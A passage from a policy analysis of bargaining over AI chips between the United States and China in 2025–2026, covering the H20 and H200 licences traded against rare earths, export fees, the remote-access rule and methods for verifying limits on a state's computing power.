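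Even when offers were binding, responders refused roughly 30 per cent of them. The average refused offer was 23.3, well above the 15 that a responder could in theory expect from the contest. Players who fought actually earned less than 15. Responders accepted 17 per cent of offers below 20, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some players enjoyed winning for its own sake, and that others resented an unequal split proposed by someone who had been given the stronger role by chance. Governments may well react similarly. In a Foreign Ministry statement published by the Acronym Institute (2002), North Korea complained that a big country was threatening a small one, which was a complaint about status as much as oil.

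The students never knowingly met the same partner twice, so they could not build a reputation or punish someone who had cheated them. Governments can do both, which should make unenforceable payments more useful between states than they were in the laboratory. But AI technology would strengthen a state that received it and then broke its promise of restraint, whereas the money gave no advantage in the contest to a student who took it and then fought.

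## AI chips and rare earths in US–China trade talks

The nuclear bargains exchanged technology for a promise about how the recipient would use it. In 2025 the United States and China instead linked American AI chips to rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets in electric cars and weapons. This appears to be the only case so far in which a government has traded a rival's access to AI hardware for a concession on another issue.

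### The H20 ban and the magnet shortage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, responded in late 2023 with the H20, a chip weak enough to sell legally in China. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that the H20 has too little computing power to suit the training of large models. But it has plenty of memory, which makes it good for inference, or running a trained model.

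On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The administration cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the requirement was to last "for the indefinite future". On the same day the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. Shortly before, China, which supplies about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, had added seven of them to its list of goods that need an export licence. According to Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, rare earth exports from China stopped entirely while officials demanded licence applications, and factories in the United States and Europe ran short.

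The two governments negotiated in Geneva in May and in London in June, and both added restrictions around the time of the talks. The US Commerce Department warned that using AI chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, would break American export rules. China held back licences for rare earths and magnets. By late May the United States had also blocked sales of chip-design software and aircraft parts. After the London talks, the United States announced that it would lift some controls in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

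It did not make clear whether AI chips were included. On 9 June a senior official said the United States was willing to lift controls on certain chips in exchange for rare earths. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths." Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* reports that he pointed to the H20 ban as proof that the administration was doing the opposite.

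Five weeks later Bessent gave a different account. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government would grant it H20 licences, and the next day Bessent called the H20 ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* reports that he described the result as a "mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips in the trade deals "with the magnets".

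What the United States gained from the July arrangement depends on the starting point. In March 2025, Nvidia could sell H20s to China and American factories could buy Chinese magnets. The arrangement roughly restored that position, so neither country had gained anything since March. Compared with June, the United States had given China access to AI chips in exchange for minerals. But American manufacturers were the ones running out of supplies, so the chips look more like a side payment Washington made to get the magnets than a technology China was compensating the United States for.

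### Whether Washington imposed the ban in order to trade it

Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to Lutnick on 27 July (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They argued that either the H20 endangered national security and the administration was now letting China buy a dangerous chip, or it did not and the administration had restricted a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks. They also noted that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, had testified in June that he did not approve controls for bargaining purposes.

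The ban probably began as a security measure that someone later found useful in the talks. The idea was older than the trade war. Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, had warned the administration in January 2025 that uncontrolled H20s could help China develop advanced AI. The officials who called the ban a bargaining chip in July also had a motive to do so, since they had to explain why they had dropped it and would have preferred to say they had got something in return. There is still some evidence that the ban was always meant for trading. It came on the day of the tariff increase, and Rhodium Group notes that the department never turned the April letter into a formal rule.

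A state's reason for restricting a technology matters in any later bargain. If it imposed the restriction only to be paid for lifting it, the payment does not compensate it for a loss, and its rival can impose restrictions for the same purpose. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls a negotiable part of trade, and had "finally succeeded". He added that allies would wonder why they should restrict their own sales of chip-making equipment when the United States was prepared to trade its restrictions away. Like the inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these controls depend on other suppliers keeping to them, because China could otherwise buy from the Netherlands and Japan much of what it needs to make its own chips.

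The administration mostly defended itself by arguing that it had given up very little. Bessent said that Huawei already had a chip equivalent to the H20, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 "heavily deprecated". Lutnick wanted China to buy enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which would deny Huawei the revenue and users it needed to improve.

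Bessent's argument is reasonable up to a point, because a sharer loses little by selling what the recipient can get elsewhere. But China may not have been able to get enough equivalent chips elsewhere. Rhodium Group cites an internal US government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while others estimated 700,000 or more. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. That batch alone was more than three times the lower estimate of Huawei's output for the year. It is also not obvious why China would have released rare earths in the July bargain to get the H20 if the chip was worth so little to it.

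### A fee paid to the US Treasury

In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licences. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher quoted by Gordon, saw the fee as an add-on to a decision the administration had already made in the trade talks.

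Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that if the chips were too dangerous to sell, a 15 per cent fee would not make them safer, and it might leave American companies with less money to compete. The article also warned that other companies might expect to pay for exemptions from security rules.

The worked example supports the first objection. If Nvidia pays the fee out of its profits, the money only moves from an American company to the American government, and the sharer's score stays at −2. If Nvidia passes the fee on to Chinese customers through higher prices, it becomes a real side payment, but it would have to be very large to compensate a sharer that cares mainly about its lead in AI.

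The fee brought in little from the H20 because China told its companies to stop buying it. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips posed security risks, after an American official suggested that they might include location tracking. By late August, about 700,000 unfinished H20s sat unused at a packaging company, and Nvidia had stopped production.

### The October truce and the H200

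The summer's arrangement did not last long. On 29 September 2025 the United States announced that it would extend its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October. reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage, gives the main terms. China paused the October controls for a year, while the United States postponed the subsidiaries rule and halved a 20 per cent tariff tied to the drug fentanyl. Bessent said that China would buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry promised only to expand trade in farm products. China also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium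 and antimony, which go into chips and military equipment. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls.

Most of these concessions removed or postponed restrictions that one side had recently imposed or threatened, but Trump's next decision went further. On 8 December he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a previous-generation chip that China had never been allowed to buy. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a critical brief from a Washington research institute, describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The decision came just after federal prosecutors announced arrests in a case about smuggling H200s and similar chips to China. The US attorney in the case called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority".

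The Commerce Department published the licence terms in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The department would review each application separately instead of presuming that it should refuse.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that had gone to American customers for domestic use.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
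- Chinese buyers had to follow export-compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips would face a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

The H200 passes through the United States because of the tariff. A Taiwanese company makes the chip, so it would not normally go there. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) notes that some commentators regard the arrangement as an illegal fee for a licence.

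These terms did more for American security than the fee of August 2025. The condition on production capacity partly addressed Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that American companies and universities were waiting months for chips while Nvidia sold to China. The ceiling on shipments limited China's gain directly, but it also limited Nvidia's sales. If halving the number of chips halves both countries' gains in the worked example, the sharer gains 1 and the recipient 5, and the sharer's score is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the deal is still bad for the sharer, but less so. Screening out military buyers could do better, like the promises of peaceful use in the nuclear bargains, but once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, it is easy to change who uses it.

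Brookings made the best case for selling the H200. It argued that the strictest controls make sense only if superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks) is close, because a short delay might then decide the contest. In February 2026 it saw no sign of this and thought progress had stalled. AI models kept improving quickly for the rest of the year, so this part of the argument now looks weak. Brookings also noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a capable model entirely on Chinese chips, which would weaken the case for controls whatever the pace of progress.

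Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agreed that chips were losing their importance, because developers were finding ways to do more with less computing power and smugglers were getting round the controls. It recommended that the United States and its allies add other controls, such as limits on access to models through cloud services. The same evidence could support selling chips sooner, because if American chips will matter less each year, the United States can get more for them now than later.

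### Hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that China had not yet approved any purchases, and that officials were considering requiring each buyer to purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips too. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026), none of the ten approved Chinese companies had received an H200 by the time Trump visited Beijing in mid-May.

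American licensing did not cause the delay in deliveries. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200. In August China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. The United States allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

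In November, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries the story, also reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If all ten approved companies had received that many, the total would have been about 100,000, roughly a ninth of the number the United States had approved.

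The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October. If those sales covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000. A server with eight H200s was selling unofficially in mainland China for about $900,000, or more than $110,000 per chip. Either most of the stockpile was not part of those sales or the estimate is too high. A 25 per cent charge on $2.4 billion would have come to at most $600 million. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, so the Treasury could collect it even on chips that never got beyond Hong Kong.

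On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told CNBC that it was no longer shipping the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, so Nvidia may simply have been retiring an old product. Many reports treated the halt as a blow to the deal between the two governments.

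### Why China turned down the chips

Chinese companies clearly wanted H200s, since the unofficial price of a server had tripled in a year, but the Chinese government held back for several reasons.

American officials had given China one reason to avoid relying on American chips. Lutnick said publicly that the purpose of selling them was to make Chinese developers dependent, and no government would want to depend on a rival that had banned the H20 indefinitely and then released it three months later. Gorbachev had doubted in 1986 that the United States would ever share its missile defense technology, and Chinese officials had more reason to doubt that chip sales would continue once their companies relied on them.

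China's chip makers also needed customers. According to CNA, The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips were weakest at training, so the plan filled the largest gap and left the rest of the market to Huawei and others.

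A year earlier, Rhodium Group had seen another incentive for China to improve its own chips. The Trump administration justified each relaxation by saying that China already had similar chips, so every Chinese improvement would give the United States a reason to offer better ones. China could therefore gain more by supporting Huawei than by filling its data centres with H200s.

Refusing also did China less harm than it appears, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, at least until the United States moved to restrict such remote access on 16 November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, had forecast that rented foreign machines would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

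China may not have asked for the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describes the licensing arrangement as one that Washington and Beijing negotiated. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, says that Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, brokered it. If the second account is more accurate, Nvidia was the main party seeking the concession, and Chinese leaders had no particular obligation to welcome it. They could still value the precedent, because once the United States had agreed to negotiate over one chip, they could ask about the next.

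### Minerals and tariffs in 2026

China also delivered less than American manufacturers had hoped for. Tech Times reported that its rare-earth exports in May 2026 were roughly half their level before the restrictions, though this figure may be unreliable, since the same article wrongly attributes the April 2025 H20 ban to the Biden administration. But the October truce had paused only the newest controls, so exporters still needed licences under the April 2025 rules, and China could slow shipments without formally violating the truce.

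The United States could hardly accuse China of breaking a chips-for-minerals agreement, because no public text specified how many magnets China would supply in return for chips. American officials had also denied that chips and minerals were connected. A hidden link is easier to defend before a legislature, but neither side can show that the other has defaulted. The link in the Berlin settlement of 1972 was much clearer because both halves took effect on the same day.

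Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the two governments extended their truce by two months, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*. China postponed its planned rare-earth restrictions until 10 January 2027 and agreed to buy more soybeans, and some tariff relief stayed in place. The leaders also set up a channel to discuss AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

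Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on remote access. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

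The Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the remote-access rule violated the two leaders' agreement, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its expiring suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then ordered 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. The Chinese scholar Zhao Minghao explains in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that his government was keeping the dispute over chips separate from the truce, but could still escalate if Washington went further.

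China kept supplying minerals after the United States tightened its chip rules and after most of the H200s failed to arrive. This was a change from 2025, when each new restriction quickly led to another. The continued supply suggests that China was trading minerals for lower tariffs and calmer relations at least as much as for chips.

Both governments were still building leverage. On 30 November the United States warned its companies about the risks of doing business in China. A former Trump official, quoted in Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, said the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's control of critical minerals. The same day, China announced export controls on some walking robots and their components.

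As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a report on a German investors' site, says the package of tariff cuts was not yet final. If the two leaders do not extend the truce, China's suspended rare-earth controls and an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods can return on 10 January.

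### Who received the payment

The concessions went to different people, and few of them had anything to do with AI.

| Concession | Who bears the cost | Who benefits | Effect on China's gain in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth licences | China, which gives up some leverage | American manufacturers, including arms makers | None |
| Purchases of soybeans and aircraft | Chinese buyers | American farmers and Boeing | None |
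| 15 or 25 per cent charge on chips | Nvidia, or its customers if prices rise | The US Treasury | Little, unless higher prices reduce sales |
| Ceiling on H200 shipments | Nvidia and its Chinese customers | American security agencies, indirectly | Reduces it |
| Screening of buyers | Nvidia and its Chinese customers | American security agencies | Reduces military use, if it works |

That may matter because the American government did not bargain as a single party. Factories that needed magnets gained from the deal, while the officials responsible for staying ahead of China in AI got only the licence conditions. None of the reported terms set the revenue aside for them or for American AI research. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks doubted that Trump had consulted the relevant departments before releasing the H20, because the *New York Times* had reported that he decided during an hour-long meeting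 with Huang.

China's commitments to supply minerals were also much shorter than the loss they were supposed to offset. An H200 chip can run for years in a Chinese data centre, but China promised the minerals for a year at first and then for a few weeks at a time. If China stopped supplying them, the United States could withhold its next shipment of chips but could not recover the earlier ones.

Gallium and germanium are the closest to the right form of payment, since they are used in chips and could support American production. Magnets at least helped American weapons makers, but that benefit was due to end because from 1 January 2027 American defence contractors may no longer buy them from China.

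## Limiting the recipient's computing power and checking the limit

A limit on computing power would slow the recipient's progress in AI, which China's concessions on minerals and soybeans did not do. A recipient needs chips to use a model, and the number of chips determines how many copies it can run at once and whether it can train a successor. A country with a thousand chips could serve a few ministries and research institutes, while one with a million could use the same model across its economy and army while training the next one.

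In the worked example above, the sharer would agree only if such a limit took away 4 of the recipient's gain of 10. The recipient would still accept, since any gain above about 0.7 would leave it better off than no deal. But a ceiling on all of a country's computing power would also hold back the models it was building for itself, and that loss could easily exceed the value of the shared technology.

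### The American rule on rented chips

The closest existing measure to a limit on a recipient's computing power is the American rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could rent time on the most advanced American AI chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, even though they could not legally buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said the rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

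The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16).

A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The same threshold applies to access by companies based in Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed the threshold. BIS considers each application separately, so sales above the threshold are not automatically banned.

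"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and a seller cannot avoid it by not asking questions. The seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also required when someone else uses the rented chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

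According to National Law Review (2026), a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the sale must get its own authorisation, and one that was already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people, is exempt.

None of this caps China's total computing power. The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. If Chinese companies rented 700 H100s in each of 100 large, separate data centres, they would have 70,000 chips without crossing the threshold at any centre. Joining the centres to train one model would probably make them count as linked,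 but the companies could run copies of a finished model in all 100 without linking them. The rule also leaves out chips in the United States, which Chinese companies could still rent, and chips that China makes and uses at home.

The United States imposed the rule without bargaining, so China received nothing in return and made no promises. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, quotes China's Commerce Ministry accusing Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. American officials can enforce the rule only through the companies that sell and house the chips, most of which want to keep their Chinese customers.

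BIS also claimed that renting out the chips in this way had required a licence since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside export rules. BIS had also backed a bill in Congress to extend its powers over remote access. A government considering an American compute limit would have good reason to worry that Washington might later reinterpret the limit too.

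### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had set national quotas. The Diffusion Rule left close allies almost unrestricted and shut out China and other countries under arms embargoes. Most of the world fell into a middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Each customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

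The government of a middle-tier country could double its chip quota by making an agreement with Washington on security and export controls, and data-centre operators could get larger allowances if BIS approved them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that approved operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026.

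This rule was closer to a bargain than the remote-access rule, because the importing country gave something up in return for computing power. But the United States wrote the terms alone and never offered them to its main rival. The American chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government had not formally consulted the industry and that the rule was "poorly calibrated". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

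The quotas limited imports over a period, as the later caps on H200 sales did. A limit on how many chips a recipient owns would be harder to administer, because someone would first have to find out how many it already has.

### What 750 chips can do

A cluster of 750 H100s would be just under the threshold in the remote-access rule. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they manage 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would do

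750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly 200 times as many, and would take the cluster more than 50 years. Training with 8-bit numbers could about halve the time, which would still be far too long for training a model like Grok 4 to be practical.

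Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025 it ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The servers produced 168 billion tokens (pieces of words) that day, or about 8,600 a second each. At that rate, 750 H100s in 94 servers would produce about 800,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek's users each received about 20 tokens a second, so the cluster could run about 40,000 copies of the model at once, counting each stream of output as a copy.

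This estimate assumes a model about the same size as DeepSeek's, a similar mix of requests and equally good engineering. A frontier model might need much more hardware to run, especially on long tasks that require keeping a lot of text in memory. If each copy needed ten times as much hardware, the cluster could still run 4,000.

A limit of this size would therefore do much more to stop the recipient from training a rival model than from using the one it received. That may be enough if the sharer mainly fears the recipient's next model. But several thousand copies of the present model could be too many if the sharer fears what the recipient could do with them, such as looking for weaknesses in the sharer's computer networks.

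A recipient that holds the model's weights can adapt that model instead of training a new one from scratch. Adapting it usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original, so a limit meant to prevent the recipient from training a frontier model from scratch would still leave it with plenty of computing power for adaptation.

### The limits in a proposed treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has proposed much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and would be monitored. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s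 would have to be in a monitored facility.

The table shows how long it would take to do these numbers of operations, again at 40 per cent of maximum speed.

| Training run | Operations | On 750 H100s | On 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty's threshold for monitoring | 10^22 | 9 hours | 18 days |
| Treaty's ban | 10^24 | 39 days | 5 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 5 months | 20 years |
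| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 2,500 years |

A cluster small enough to escape the American licence requirement could thus break the treaty's ban in less than six weeks. The cluster limit is low enough that secretly breaking the ban on a single unmonitored cluster would take a very long time, although 16 chips could pass the lower threshold in less than three weeks. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

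These limits would apply to the United States as well as China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI, but they accept this because they think continuing the race is more dangerous. A compute limit meant to compensate a state for sharing AI would instead restrict only the recipient, or restrict it more than the sharer, so that the sharer could keep its lead.

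### Checking a limit, from the factory to the chip

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways to check whether a state with the money and skill to cheat is obeying limits on its computing power. They thought most of the technical methods would need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access could often make those methods unnecessary.

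An inspector would start by counting chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so the inspector can compare the number produced with the number that buyers declare. A shortfall in the declared number suggests someone is hiding chips. The inspector learns how much computing power the recipient has and who holds it, but not how it is used. Counting could begin soon for new chips, but those already sold would be much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and small sites are easy to miss.

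The count would have to include Chinese-made chips, which would mean putting inspectors in the factories that make them. American export controls are meant to hold these factories back, so China would reasonably suspect that what the inspectors learned about production would help the United States choose its next restrictions.

Chips could help to prove their location after they leave the factory. A server at a known place would send a message to a chip, which would sign its reply with a secret key that only that chip holds. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip over fibre takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. This would show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to Beijing, for example, but not what it was doing in either place.

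A location check can show the inspector only a chip's general area, which would ease the Soviet worry that inspectors would find targets. The method needs new chips or an extra processor attached to old ones. It also needs much better protection for the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could let another machine answer in the chip's place.

Visiting the data centres is the least technical method. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none have been removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately, given permission. Inspectors also learn exactly where each data centre is and probably how it gets its power, which would be useful for planning a military attack.

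During a visit, inspectors could also check a limit on the connections between chips. Chips training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips answering questions mostly receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model efficiently, but the groups would struggle to train a large one together.

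This seems the most promising check for a sharer that wants the recipient to use a model but not build its successor. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and engineers could implement it with small changes to existing equipment. It would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, and it would not limit the number of copies of the model.

To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors would have to check the jobs themselves. The data centre would log every job, and the inspectors would rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. They could then add up the hours the verified jobs had taken and work out whether enough computing time was left over for a secret training run.

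This is much harder when there are many data centres. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 750 H100s has 1.62 million chip-hours in 90 days, so if inspectors could account for 60 per cent of them, too few would remain for a violation. With ten such data centres working together, inspectors would have to account for about 96 per cent. With 100, they would need to account for more than 99.5 per cent, and ordinary gaps in the records could hide the run.

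Checking workloads also reveals the most about the recipient's work, because the verifier may need its code, data and models to rerun a job. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but setting one up would be hard. Measuring power use from outside would reveal much less, but a state that knew about the measurements could probably disguise a training run.

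The most ambitious proposal would have the hardware enforce the limit itself. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record what the chip holds in memory, compare this with the declared job, or block the chip from connecting to others. It would report to the inspector only whether the chip's use had complied with the rules. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

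Each government would still have to trust a device that its rival might have sabotaged. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design the device together, or that each supplies a processor and the chip works only when both agree. Each side could also build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would want that case to be as strong as possible.

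Someone would also have to check that the factory had made the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of one in 1,000 in detail. If an attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 per cent, but with 100 it would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling should therefore work better against a secret training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

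People could reveal what this equipment missed. Interviewing engineers and protecting whistleblowers would cost less than the equipment, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. It is less clear how many engineers would speak freely under a government that considered the violation a matter of national survival.

### Chips that nobody has counted

Domestic production is probably the most serious problem for an American limit on Chinese computing power. Even if Huawei made only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, the low estimate mentioned earlier, and each did half the work of an H100, the year's output would match the computing power of more than 130 clusters at the remote-access threshold. Working together at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, those chips could in about five months do as many operations as Grok 4's training took. The United States can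 make it harder for Huawei to produce chips, and the November rule tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make, but only a bargain could get China to count the chips it makes itself.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

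Supporters of verification can reply that inspectors do not have to find every chip if they can find a large violation quickly. A cheating state would need about 160,000 H100s to match Grok 4's training in 90 days, and the chips and their cooling would use about 200 megawatts. It could use only 40,000 if it ran them for a year, but it would have to keep the violation secret for that long. Aarne and Petrie likewise assume that a state can deter violations by retaliating when it detects them.

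The worked example shows why the speed of detection matters. Suppose the recipient loses 4 over ten years by accepting the limit, or 0.4 a year, and monitored access to the sharer's model is worth the remaining 6. If the recipient cheats and the sharer finds out after six months, the recipient has gained 0.2. The sharer can then cut off the service, and the recipient loses the 5.7 it would have received over the rest of the ten years. Cheating would not be worthwhile unless the recipient expected to go undetected for a long time.

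The reply is much weaker if the sharer has handed over the weights, because it has no service to cut off. The reply also depends on the benefits of cheating arriving gradually. If the recipient finishes training a powerful model before anyone notices, it keeps the model. Detection therefore has to take less time than the training run, and a lower limit leaves less time. A state with 7,500 hidden H100s could break the proposed treaty's ban in four days. The American planners of 1946 wanted about a year's warning.

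Fast detection also requires more inspectors and more access, and the cost of checking can decide whether a bargain is worth making at all.

### Why a recipient would resist a permanent ceiling

A limit measured in TPP accounts for faster chips, since the recipient may own fewer of them, but not for better methods. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the 200-fold gap between the threshold cluster and Grok 4 would close in about five years. The cluster could then train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 90 days without adding any chips.

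Scher and colleagues would let their coalition change its thresholds and restrict research into better algorithms. The research restrictions would slow the erosion of the limit, but someone would have to police what scientists wrote and discussed, which is much more intrusive than counting machines. Sharing AI could also speed up the erosion, because the recipient could use a model that was good at research to look for more efficient methods.

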